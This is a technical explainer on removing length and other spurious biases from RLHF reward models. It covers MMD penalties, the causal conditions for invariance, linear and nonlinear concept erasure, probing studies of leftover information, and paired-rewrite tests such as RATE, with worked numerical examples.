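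where a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ are independent draws from Q. The first and last terms are the average similarity within each group, and the middle term uses the average similarity between the groups. If the groups have the same distribution, the three terms cancel.

The choice of kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD can detect. A Gaussian kernel, which makes similarity fall off smoothly with distance, gives an MMD of zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) lists it among the "characteristic" kernels, which have this property, and gives the linear kernel as an example that lacks it.

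For a yes-or-no signal, the penalty is the MMD between the two groups' rewards. Length has too many values for that, so Wang and colleagues sort responses into M bins by length and add up the MMD over all pairs of bins. The full training objective is

L = −mean of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + λ Σ MMD(Pₘ, Pₘ′)

where the sum runs over pairs of bins m and m′, Pₘ is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Wang and colleagues also describe the penalty as acting on the model's internal representation instead of the reward.

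If one length bin covers responses of 100 to 200 words, the model can still favour 190 words over 110. Narrower bins would separate these lengths, but each would contain fewer responses from a training batch, making the estimated distances noisier.

### Where the penalty meets linear erasure

With a linear kernel on activations, k(h, h′) = h·h′, the penalty involves only the group means. Let μ₁ be the mean activation of long responses and μ₀ that of short ones. For independent draws, the average of a dot product is the dot product of the averages, so

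MMD² = μ₁·μ₁ − 2μ₁·μ₀ + μ₀·μ₀ = |μ₁ − μ₀|² = |δ|²

This δ is the difference in means that LEACE and difference-of-means projection set to zero, so the penalty is zero exactly when linear guardedness holds. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where δ = (1, 2), the penalty on activations is 1² + 2² = 5. The penalty on the reward is the squared gap in mean reward, 1.5² = 2.25.

Erasure removes δ exactly, whereas training with the penalty trades δ off against accuracy on the preference pairs, so some of the gap usually remains at any finite λ. The penalty does let the network learn other features that predict preference without separating the groups. Less usefully, the network can also lower the penalty by shrinking all its rewards, since halving them cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any ranking.

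A Gaussian kernel imposes a stricter requirement than linear erasure can meet. In an earlier example, three-quarters of the long responses scored 1, the rest scored −3, and every short response scored 0. The means are equal, so the linear-kernel penalty is zero. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2), the squared MMD is 0.71, so training would push the two distributions together.

### When good answers tend to be long

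Suppose good and bad answers are equally common, and 80 percent of good answers but only 20 percent of bad ones are long. A perfect reward gives 1 to every good answer and 0 to every bad one, so it is invariant to length. Yet its mean is 0.8 for long answers, because 80 percent of them are good, and 0.2 for short ones. A linear-kernel penalty squares the difference between these means, so it is 0.6² = 0.36.

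The table compares it with two rewards that satisfy an unconditional penalty, meaning one that compares all long answers with all short ones.

| Reward | Good, long | Good, short | Bad, long | Bad, short | Mean, long | Mean, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Equal means | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Equal distributions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

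The reward in the second row closes the gap in means by deducting 0.6 points from every long answer. It still ranks good answers above bad ones, but it is no longer invariant, because padding now lowers the score. A Gaussian kernel would still penalize it because the two distributions differ: most long answers score 0.4 and most short ones score 0. The reward in the last row has zero penalty under every kernel, but it ranks bad long answers above good long ones. Any reward that depends only on quality and length, and has identical distributions for long and short answers, either is constant or ranks bad answers above good ones at one of the two lengths. A real model has more features and a finite λ, so it would reach a compromise, but the penalty still moves it away from the perfect reward.

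A conditional penalty compares long and short answers of the same quality and adds up the results:

MMD(long good, short good) + MMD(long bad, short bad)

The perfect reward gives 1 to both groups of good answers and 0 to both groups of bad ones, so its conditional penalty is zero. With a linear kernel, the conditional penalty would be 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 for the reward with equal means and 2 for the reward with equal distributions.

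### The right comparison depends on the causal structure

Veitch and colleagues proved which form of independence an invariant score must satisfy, depending on how the data arose.

- **The text causes the label, and an outside factor affects both the label and the signal.** For example, one website might have generous raters and also happen to attract long posts. An invariant score is then independent of length overall.
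- **The label causes the text.** A student who knows the solution writes a different answer from one who does not, and students who know it may also write more. An invariant score is then independent of length among answers with the same label. The 80/20 example has this structure, with quality as the label.
- **The text causes the label, but someone selected the examples by label and signal.** A developer might have kept mostly long winners and short losers. An invariant score is again independent of length within each label, provided that the rest of the text carries no further information about the label once the unaffected part and the length are known.

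Fawkes and Evans give a more general rule. An invariant score is independent of the signal among texts that match on a valid adjustment set, a group of variables that accounts for every non-causal link between the signal and the score.

Annotators read a response before they judge it, so in reward modeling the text causes the label. Wang and colleagues derive the unconditional penalty from a causal diagram with this direction. Their derivation also requires the part of the text that length doesn't affect to be statistically independent of length, which fails if a writer's skill or the type of prompt influences both quality and length. Knowing that the text causes the label is therefore not enough to choose a penalty.

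Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional penalty, but they grouped responses by whether annotators chose or rejected them rather than by quality. Suppose annotators choose 90 percent of good long answers, 70 percent of good short ones, 30 percent of bad long ones and 10 percent of bad short ones. In the 80/20 data, 92 percent of the chosen long answers are then good, against 64 percent of the chosen short ones. The perfect reward therefore still has a gap of 0.29 between long and short answers within both the chosen and rejected groups, compared with 0.6 without grouping.

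If length and quality were unrelated in the data, the perfect reward would show no gap between long and short answers overall, but conditioning on annotators' choices would create one. Among chosen answers, 75 percent of the long ones and 87.5 percent of the short ones would be good, because annotators who like length hold short answers to a higher standard. The perfect reward would then incur a penalty for a gap that the annotators' bias had created.

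Because prompts differ, the penalty can also fall to zero while the reward model still favors shorter answers. In the earlier example, trivia answers score 2 and 1, and longer essays score 5 and 4. If each kind of prompt has its own length bin, subtracting 3 from both essay scores brings the penalty to zero under any kernel. The preference loss does not change, and the shorter answer to each question still scores one point higher. Comparing responses to the same prompt would avoid this, but preference data usually have only two responses per prompt, too few to estimate a distribution.

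### Why equal distributions do not guarantee invariance

Even the right form of independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Suppose that at every length, half of the responses are technical and half are casual. A reward model gives 1 to long technical responses and short casual ones, and 0 to the rest. Half of the long responses and half of the short ones score 1, so the score distributions match and the penalty is zero for every kernel. Yet changing the length of any response from long to short, or short to long, while keeping its style would flip its score.

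Fawkes and Evans use an example with this structure to prove that independence places no general lower bound on the share of responses whose scores would stay the same if their length changed. For a reward of 0 or 1 where a proportion p of responses scores 0 at each length, that share could be anything from |1 − 2p| to 1. At p = 0.5, the data fit perfect invariance and a reward that flips every time equally well. Conditioning on quality would not help if technical and casual responses were equally common among good and bad answers. Comparing long and short responses of the same style would reveal the flips, but a developer would first have to think of controlling for style.

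Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and Wang and colleagues present the penalty as a way to narrow the range of models that training can produce. That aim is reasonable, because a reward that adds points for length fails the check in data where quality and length are unrelated, so the penalty will discourage it. But a low penalty after training is weak evidence of invariance, because the model was trained to keep it low. Testing the model on rewrites it has not seen would give better evidence.

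### Identifying the unaffected part

Some researchers try to recover the part of the text that the signal doesn't affect and train the reward model only on that. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove when this is possible. They assume that an invertible function generates each text from hidden variables. Some of these depend on the measured signal S, and the rest, which they call bias-free, are independent of it.

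Their main theorem also assumes sufficient variability: any event that depends on the affected variables must have a different probability for at least two values of the signal S. If a learned model then reproduces the data distribution exactly and keeps one block of its variables independent of S, that block contains all the information in the bias-free variables and nothing else. The block need not recover each bias-free variable separately, because any invertible transformation of them works equally well as input to a reward model.

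The proof is by contradiction. The learned block is independent of the signal, so any event defined on it is equally likely at every signal value. If the block depended on an affected variable, some such event would also depend on that variable, and by sufficient variability, its probability would change with the signal.

This assumption excludes the flipping reward described above, since a variable that length flips without changing its distribution would violate it. It also excludes much simpler cases. Let c be a bias-free variable and s a length trace, independent of each other within each length group. Both follow normal distributions with variance 1, and s has mean 0 for short responses and mean 1 for long ones. Now consider the mixture

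u = c + (s − 0.5)²

The squared term has the same distribution in both groups, because s averages half a point below 0.5 in one and half a point above it in the other. So u is independent of length, and u and s together determine c. A model could learn u as its bias-free variable and fit the data perfectly, yet padding that moved s from 0 to 2 would still raise u by 2. The theorem does not apply because s has the same 34 percent chance of lying between 0 and 1 in both groups.

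Ng and colleagues state that two values of the signal are enough, but with continuous hidden variables the assumption cannot hold for a two-valued signal. More values would expose this particular mixture. But for any finite number of values, Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that some event depends only on the affected variables and has probability one half at every value. The method's theoretical guarantee is therefore weaker than it appears, although the method may still work well. On synthetic data with a two-valued signal, the learned and true bias-free variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

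Defining "bias-free" as independent of the signal is a separate limitation. In the 80/20 example, quality depends on length, so the method would count quality among the affected variables and discard it. The theorem therefore covers the same cases as the unconditional penalty and has the same difficulty with deserved differences.

Ng and colleagues' second result covers unmeasured signals. It assumes several annotators whose rewards are linear functions of different subsets of the hidden variables. If the annotators differ enough, the method can recover the variables that all of them use. These shared variables are the bias-free ones only if every annotator uses every bias-free variable and no spurious variable influences all of them. If every annotator preferred long answers, the method would treat length as part of quality.

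Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also use no measured signal, but they offer no such theorem. They split the activation into a causal part, which feeds the reward head, and a non-causal part. They remove preference information from the non-causal part by training the model against an adversary, a second network that predicts preference from that part. They also limit how much information the causal part can hold, which may remove redundant features. However, length predicts preference in biased data. Nothing in the objective marks length as non-causal, and the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal part, where it belongs.

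### What preference data cannot settle

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which choices in preference data reveal what causes them. They treat a prompt and its two responses as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the annotator's choice as the outcome. Three conditions are sufficient:

1. The recorded choice is the one the annotator would make when shown those texts.
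2. No unmeasured factor influences both which texts an annotator sees and which response the annotator prefers.
3. Every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Under these conditions, the log-odds of the observed choices equal the difference between the two responses' rewards.

No data set could contain every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace the third condition with a weaker one. Theirs requires that a set of hidden features capture everything that affects the reward, and that every combination of those features be possible. If complete answers were never short, no amount of data could separate the value of completeness from the value of length. The 80/20 data contain all four combinations of quality and length, so separation is possible in principle, but it depends on the 20% of answers that break the pattern.

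Strong correlations make separation difficult even when it is still possible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set the true reward to one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. On test pairs where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5 percent after training with no correlation to 57.8 percent after training with a correlation of 0.9. On new examples that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent, so an ordinary test set would barely have revealed the problem. The correlation between truthfulness and instruction following in the full data set, UltraFeedback, is 0.63.

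The second condition fails when people write the prompts whose answers they judge. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and may prefer such answers. A reward model trained on their choices could wrongly predict that everyone likes jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a similar situation with users who cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness. When each group wrote only its own type of prompt, none of their three models exceeded 55 percent accuracy in predicting one group's choices on the other group's prompts. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), a review, also warns that selective data collection makes it hard to identify causes from preferences.

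In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), standard reward models soon stopped improving with more preference pairs. The paper attributes this to the models' reliance on spurious features. Its own method also uses annotators' stated reasons for their choices, which provide information that the choices alone lack.

A feature is spurious in the causal sense if it affects true quality only through other listed features. Lamparth and colleagues give three conditions under which observed data can reveal this: the features vary freely enough, no hidden factor influences both the features and the reward, and no causal effects happen to cancel out. Preference data do not guarantee any of these conditions. Without them, measuring a feature's direct effect requires an intervention, such as changing the length of a response while holding everything else fixed.

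Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting preference data this way, deliberately controlling the features of the responses. Such an experiment could show how much length changes annotators' choices, but not whether the reward should include that effect.

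## Probing studies: what can still be recovered after removal

Suppose that after an edit, long answers have an activation of 2 or −2 with equal probability, and short answers always have an activation of 0. Both groups average 0, so length is linearly guarded, meaning that no linear probe beats a constant guess under a convex loss. But the absolute value of the activation is 2 for every long answer and 0 for every short one, so a probe that uses the absolute value can recover length exactly. Recovering an erased concept with a nonlinear predictor is called nonlinear recovery.

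The leftover information can affect which answer is selected. If the reward equals this activation and half of the sampled answers are long, one answer in four scores 2. The chance that at least one of eight answers scores 2 is 1 − 0.75⁸, so best-of-8 selection returns a long answer about 90 percent of the time.

Most evidence on nonlinear recovery comes from fairness and privacy research, where the worry is that someone will train a new predictor on the edited vectors. In a finished reward model, the only predictor that matters is the reward head. If another predictor can recover the removed signal, that is a warning, but it does not prove that the score is biased.

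### Gender in debiased word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two methods for removing gender from these vectors. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues made the Hard-Debiased embeddings by setting each gender-neutral word's component along a gender direction to zero. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained the GN-GloVe embeddings to concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which a user can drop.

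Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 most gender-biased words in the original vectors, half male-biased and half female-biased. They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of these words and tested it on the other 4,000. It identified the original bias of 88.9 percent of the test words from the Hard-Debiased vectors, compared with 98.3 percent before debiasing. For GN-GloVe, it identified 96.5 percent, compared with 98.7 percent before debiasing. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

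Some of this information was linear. When k-means sorted the Hard-Debiased vectors of the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without gender labels, the clusters matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words. K-means divides two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have done as well. The gender direction, which came from ten word pairs, evidently missed much of the linear difference between male-biased and female-biased words. A length direction fitted to a narrow set of answers could miss part of the length signal in the same way.

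### Adversarial training

Removing a concept during training can also leave it recoverable. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to turn tweets into vectors and classify them from those vectors. The two tasks were to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. At the same time, they trained an adversary to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the vector, and adjusted the first network to make the adversary fail. Their race labels came from a model that used location and wording, so the labels mostly reflect dialect.

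The adversary's accuracy stayed around 50 percent, which is chance because the data were balanced. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets.

| Task | Author's trait | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training (%) | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training (%) |
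|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, adversarial training roughly halved the attacker's advantage over chance in predicting race on the sentiment task, but barely reduced it for gender. Attackers also succeeded on the tweets used in adversarial training, so overfitting does not explain why they outperformed the adversary. They probably did better because they learned from fixed vectors, while the adversary had to keep adapting to vectors that changed at every step. The tweets for which attackers consistently identified the author's race contained rarer words, which appeared too seldom in training for the network to neutralise.

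Adding adversaries helped only sometimes. Training against five adversaries lowered the recovery of race on the sentiment task to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network could not learn the task. In a second data set, Elazar and Goldberg made race correlate with sentiment. One adversary reduced recovery on this data from 73.5 to 60.6 percent, two only to 70.8, and five to 58.6. With five, sentiment accuracy also fell, from 79.5 to 71.5 percent.

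The same caution applies to the adversary in Yang and colleagues' factored reward model. Even if the adversary fails to predict preference from the non-causal part of the activation, a new predictor might succeed. A developer can check this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new probe on unseen responses.

### Kernelised erasure

One way to remove nonlinear information is to compute nonlinear features of the activation and apply linear erasure to them. In the opening example, the features could be the activation h and its square h². Long answers then have features (2, 4) or (−2, 4), and short ones have (0, 0). The group means differ by (0, 4), so linear erasure replaces the second feature with its average, 2.

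This doesn't hide length, because squaring the first feature recovers it. In general, erasure in a feature space protects only against linear predictors in that space, as Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Converting the erased features back to ordinary activations is also difficult. A long answer now has features (2, 2), but no activation can equal 2 and have a square of 2, so a researcher has to find an activation whose features come close.

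In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied this idea with several kernels, each of which implies its own, often infinite, set of nonlinear features. They found the direction to erase by training a projection and a classifier against each other, then trained a small network to convert the result back into ordinary vectors. Their main test was to remove gender from GloVe word embeddings, from which every classifier they tried could originally predict gender with more than 99 percent accuracy.

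Classifiers that used the same kernel and settings as the erasure fell to an average accuracy of between 49 and 75 percent in predicting gender, depending on the kernel. But a neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 97 percent accuracy whichever kernel the researchers had used for erasure. Changing only the settings of a polynomial kernel raised accuracy from 59 to 98 percent.

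The erasure did little damage to other information. The similarities between word vectors correlated with human judgements of word similarity at 0.400 before erasure and at 0.387 to 0.396 afterwards. On biographies represented by the language model BERT, the accuracy of predicting a person's profession fell from 76.9 to 74.2 percent. The small size of these losses is less impressive given how much gender information remained in the word vectors.

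Linear erasure did as well as the nonlinear kernels on another measure of bias. Ravfogel and colleagues compared how close male and female first names were to scientific and artistic fields. Every kernel, including the linear one, cut the test statistic from 1.56 to about 0.74. The test measures similarity with dot products, so linear erasure can lower the statistic even when a neural network still recovers gender. The same could happen with a reward model, because its linear head also computes a dot product.

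### Density matching and the cost of full removal

To prevent any predictor from recovering the removed signal, an edit must give the groups the same distribution of activations, which can destroy a lot of information. In the opening example, all short answers have activation 0, so any fixed function of the activation gives them all the same value. Long answers must then get that value too, which makes the edited activation constant. If 2 marked good long answers and −2 marked bad ones, this edit would erase that distinction, whereas linear erasure would preserve it. Adding noise could also hide length, for instance by randomly giving each short answer 2 or −2, but short answers would then look good or bad regardless of their quality.

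Density matching is a practical version of this approach. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' edited activations, using a mixture of Gaussian kernels. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept. Their better version, Cascaded LEOPARD, equalises the group means with a form of LEACE before learning the projection. Without that step, the method removed strong linear signals poorly.

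Saillenfest and Lemberger compared it with FaRM and KRaM, two methods based on rate-distortion theory, which concerns how many bits it takes to store data at a given precision. Both train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each group so that they no longer cluster together. Saillenfest and Lemberger reimplemented both methods and used nonlinear probes to measure what remained in BERT's vectors for biographies.

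| Method | Accuracy of predicting gender (%) | Accuracy of predicting profession (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Chance | 53.5 | 33.5 |

All four edits brought gender prediction close to chance, but they lowered accuracy on profession by 14 to 29 points. On tweets, FaRM and KRaM both reduced accuracy in predicting race from 88.0 to 53.7 percent, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8 to 73.9 percent. Cascaded LEOPARD with 15 dimensions did worse on both, with 57.2 percent for race and 70.2 percent for sentiment. The tweet data were balanced so that race and sentiment were unrelated, whereas some professions have far more women than others. Length and quality are usually related too, so fully removing length from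 a reward model may reduce its accuracy more than the tweet results suggest.

The comparison also depends on the measure of erasure. By probe accuracy, LEOPARD with 50 dimensions hid gender better than FaRM. Saillenfest and Lemberger also estimated how many bits it would take to communicate everyone's gender to someone who already had the edited vectors. By this measure FaRM did better, with 236.9 kilobits against LEOPARD's 193.5. The second measure accounts for how hard the concept is to learn as well as the probe's final accuracy.

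Some of the lost accuracy is avoidable. Akbari and colleagues report that their method, Obliviator, keeps higher task accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure. It minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between nonlinear features of the activation and of the concept. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the concept are independent. Obliviator removes the concept gradually by training a series of small networks, and between rounds it rearranges the activations to make task information easier to keep. Less task accuracy was lost with activations from more capable language models, which separate concepts better.

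Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report a still better trade-off on the biographies, without using profession labels to fit the edit. They train one network to edit the vector and a second to reconstruct the original from the edited vector and the concept label. An HSIC penalty pushes the edited vector towards independence from the concept. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the independence exact, the edited vector keeps all the information in the original apart from the concept.

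Training may not reach those two conditions, and the proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. That assumption fails when good answers tend to be long, so some loss is unavoidable. In Simai and colleagues' simulation, small departures from independence caused small losses, so the method may still be useful when the concept is only weakly related to quality.

### Conditional leakage

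Erasing length across all answers can still leave it recoverable from the scores of good answers. In the earlier 80/20 example, one reward gave long and short answers the same mean score by deducting 0.6 points from every long answer. Good short answers then scored 1 and good long ones 0.4, so anyone who knew that an answer was good could tell its length from its score.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this conditional leakage and prove that it is unavoidable when the task label and the concept are associated. Translated to rewards, the argument starts with the average score of bad answers, m₁ for long ones and m₀ for short ones. Let d₁ and d₀ be the average advantage of good answers over bad ones in each group, and π₁ and π₀ the shares of good answers. The average reward of long answers is m₁ + π₁d₁, and that of short answers is m₀ + π₀d₀. Setting them equal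 gives

m₁ − m₀ = π₀d₀ − π₁d₁

If length made no difference to the average score within either quality class, m₁ would equal m₀, and d₁ and d₀ would share a single value d. The equation would then reduce to (π₀ − π₁)d = 0. Since the shares differ, d would have to be zero, and the reward would not distinguish good answers from bad ones on average. A useful linear reward can therefore give long and short answers equal means overall or within each quality class, but not both.

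Leakage is also possible when length and quality are unrelated. Suppose both are like independent coin flips, and the edited activation is 1 if an answer is either good or long but not both, and 0 otherwise. Length can't be predicted from the activation alone, but it can be worked out exactly from the activation and quality together. A method that removed all information about length from the activation, including nonlinear information, could still produce this result.

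He and colleagues measured leakage in image embeddings by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. In 19,237 chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment. In their main experiment, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 after LEACE on the data used to fit the edit, as the theory guarantees. On new patients, the best attack that did not use the diagnosis scored 0.804. The diagnosis alone would give 0.886, so comparing the attack with that baseline would have shown no extra leakage. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure.

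They also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models. After LEACE, linear probes that were not given the task label scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on new people, while small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. A lot of nonlinear information therefore remained in these modern embeddings, though image models may store facial attributes differently from how reward models store length.

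LEACE also made the X-rays less useful for diagnosis. A linear probe's AUC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Much of the diagnostic information survived in a form that a linear predictor could not use. The linear probe's drop is more relevant to reward models because a reward head is normally linear.

TC-LEACE, the alternative from He and colleagues, removes only the differences in means that remain within each task class. It restored the linear AUC to 0.865, and the leakage within diagnoses was 0.767, about the same as after LEACE. On the faces, it helped mainly when the task and the concept were strongly associated. For a reward model, it would remove the length differences among good answers and among bad answers, which requires quality labels. Fein and colleagues apply a simpler version of this idea by fitting their length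 direction on correct answers alone.

A different correction, which applied the same label-based regression as Oracle LEACE to the X-ray embeddings, made chest tubes easier for a neural network to detect among X-rays with the same diagnosis. The AUC was between 0.066 and 0.142 higher than with the original embeddings, depending on the image model. This fits EleutherAI's preliminary finding that such an edit can add information about the label in a nonlinear form.

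### A null-space test on five reward models

Fein and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative null-space projection on reward models' final activations to test how many directions a bias occupies. Each cell of the table gives the AUC of the first linear classifier, then the AUC of a second classifier trained after one direction was removed.

| Reward model | Length | Uncertainty | Position | Sycophancy | Style |
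|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 → 0.608 | 0.812 → 0.525 | 0.653 → 0.516 | 0.491 → 0.534 | 0.732 → 0.537 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 → 0.509 | 1.000 → 0.546 | 0.888 → 0.539 | 0.606 → 0.378 | 0.659 → 0.536 |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 → 0.587 | 0.869 → 0.524 | 0.642 → 0.516 | 0.613 → 0.489 | 0.669 → 0.621 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 1.000 → 0.655 | 0.931 → 0.561 | 0.935 → 0.524 | 0.771 → 0.455 | 0.723 → 0.535 |
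| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | 1.000 → 0.770 | 1.000 → 0.516 | 0.889 → 0.511 | 0.566 → 0.511 | 0.850 → 0.534 |

In the AllenAI model, removing one direction left a linear classifier almost unable to tell verbose answers from concise ones. In the smallest Skywork model, a second classifier still separated them fairly well, at 0.770, so length occupied more than one direction. Classifier performance on uncertainty and position fell close to chance in every model.

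The test behind the 0.770 removed a classifier's direction, which can leave a difference in means. Difference-of-means projection, the correction Fein and colleagues propose, would remove that difference, so we cannot conclude from the 0.770 that length would still be readable in that model after their projection. The second classifier was also linear, so the table does not measure nonlinear recovery.

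The sycophancy column only compares answers that agree with a user's wrong suggestion with answers that agree with a correct one. The first classifier's AUC was between 0.491 and 0.771, so the models' activations did not clearly separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement. Agreement itself could still be easy to detect, but removing a general agreement direction would affect both kinds. This is consistent with the mixed results Fein and colleagues got when they tried such an edit.

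After the first direction was removed, some sycophancy scores fell below 0.5, and the AllenAI model's fell to 0.378. Fein and colleagues consider this consistent with redundant encoding, in which several parts of the activation carry the same information. It could also mean that the classifier had learned chance patterns that reversed on new examples.

They group style, meaning how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models, with the biases that resist linear correction. The table only partly supports this. Before removal, style was harder to detect than length, with AUCs from 0.659 to 0.850. After one direction was removed, the AUC for style fell to about 0.54 in four of the five models, and in three of those four it was closer to chance than the AUC for length. Only the Skywork Llama model, at 0.621, kept much of its original separation. A stronger reason for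 caution about linear removal is that a linear classifier never captured style well, so the part it missed could be nonlinear.

### Whether the reward uses what a probe can read

A concept can be easy to recover without affecting the score. A linear head computes the score as w · h, so the part of the activation h perpendicular to w has no effect on it. If the head in the opening example gave zero weight to the coordinate with values 2, −2 and 0, that coordinate would not affect the reward, but a nonlinear probe would still identify length perfectly.

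Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found in *Amnesic Probing* that how accurately a probe could read a linguistic property from BERT's activations was not correlated with how much the property mattered for predicting words. They measured its importance by removing the property from the activations and observing how the predictions changed. The equivalent test for a reward model is to erase length and check how the scores and rankings change.

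That test depends on how precisely the erasure targets the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, designed a setting to make it as easy as possible for a probe to learn only the concept's own features, but the trained probe still put some weight on other features. If a length probe partly relies on completeness, removing its direction will change the scores of complete answers, and a researcher could mistake this change for evidence that the model rewards length. Removing random directions as a control shows whether the effect is specific to the chosen direction, but not whether that direction represents length or completeness.

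A failed probe is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary performed at chance on vectors from which another network of the same design could recover race. In He and colleagues' X-ray study, the linear probe had to score 0.5 on the fitting data, whatever nonlinear information remained. A negative result would be more convincing if several kinds of nonlinear probe were trained after the edit and tested on new responses. Reporting scores separately for good and bad answers would also help, since an overall average can hide leakage within either group.

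Nonlinear recovery is a greater concern when nonlinear layers follow the edit, including any the developer adds later, because they can rebuild the concept. If a fixed linear head comes directly after the edit, nonlinear information can affect the score only through the distribution of w · h. The developer can then compare the full reward distributions for long and short responses to the same prompt, especially among the highest scores. In the opening example, this comparison would show that every response scoring 2 is long, even though the averages are equal and a linear probe has an AUC of 0.5.

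## Tests with rewritten text: measuring whether a concept changes the reward

A reward model can score long responses higher than short ones even when length itself does not affect the score. In the earlier 80/20 example, the perfect reward gives long answers higher scores on average, yet padding or trimming an answer leaves its score unchanged. Deducting 0.6 points from every long answer equalises the averages but makes the score depend on length. Comparing responses to the same prompt does not isolate the effect of length, because the longer response may also be more complete.

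A paired rewrite measures the effect of length directly. Someone writes a second version of a response that differs only in length, and the reward model scores both versions. The average effect of a concept is the mean difference between the two scores:

average effect = mean of [r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

Here y(1) is the version with the concept and y(0) is the version without it. In the 80/20 example, the average effect of length is 0 for the perfect reward and −0.6 for the reward with the deduction.

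Counterfactual invariance requires a zero difference in reward for every response, so an average effect of zero does not establish it. The average also depends on which responses the researcher starts from, since lengthening short answers may change the reward more than shortening long ones.

### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

Language models produce rewrites cheaply, but they rarely change only one thing. When GPT-4o rewrites a film review to change its sentiment, for example, it also corrects the spelling, and the reward model may respond to that. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each response twice:

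1. Label each response as having the concept or lacking it.
2. Ask a language model to switch the concept and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to switch the concept back in the rewritten text.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the concept from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences over all responses.

The calculation compares the scores of two rewritten texts and doesn't use the score of the original response. The rewriter corrects the spelling in both texts, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect of that correction.

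Reber and colleagues tested this on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on the reward. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. The table shows two of their reviews, with the estimated effect of starting with a vowel.

| Original review | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two rewrites |
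|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The naive estimate, which compares the originals, is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an average of −1.0, because the rewriter removed the typos from the first review as it changed the opening. Comparing the two rewrites gives −0.05. Over the whole data set, the naive and one-rewrite estimates grew more negative as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

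They proved that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions:

- **The side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite.** The rewriter must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the concept as when it removes it.
- **The side effects add to the reward separately.** Fixing a typo must be worth the same number of points whether or not the response has the concept.

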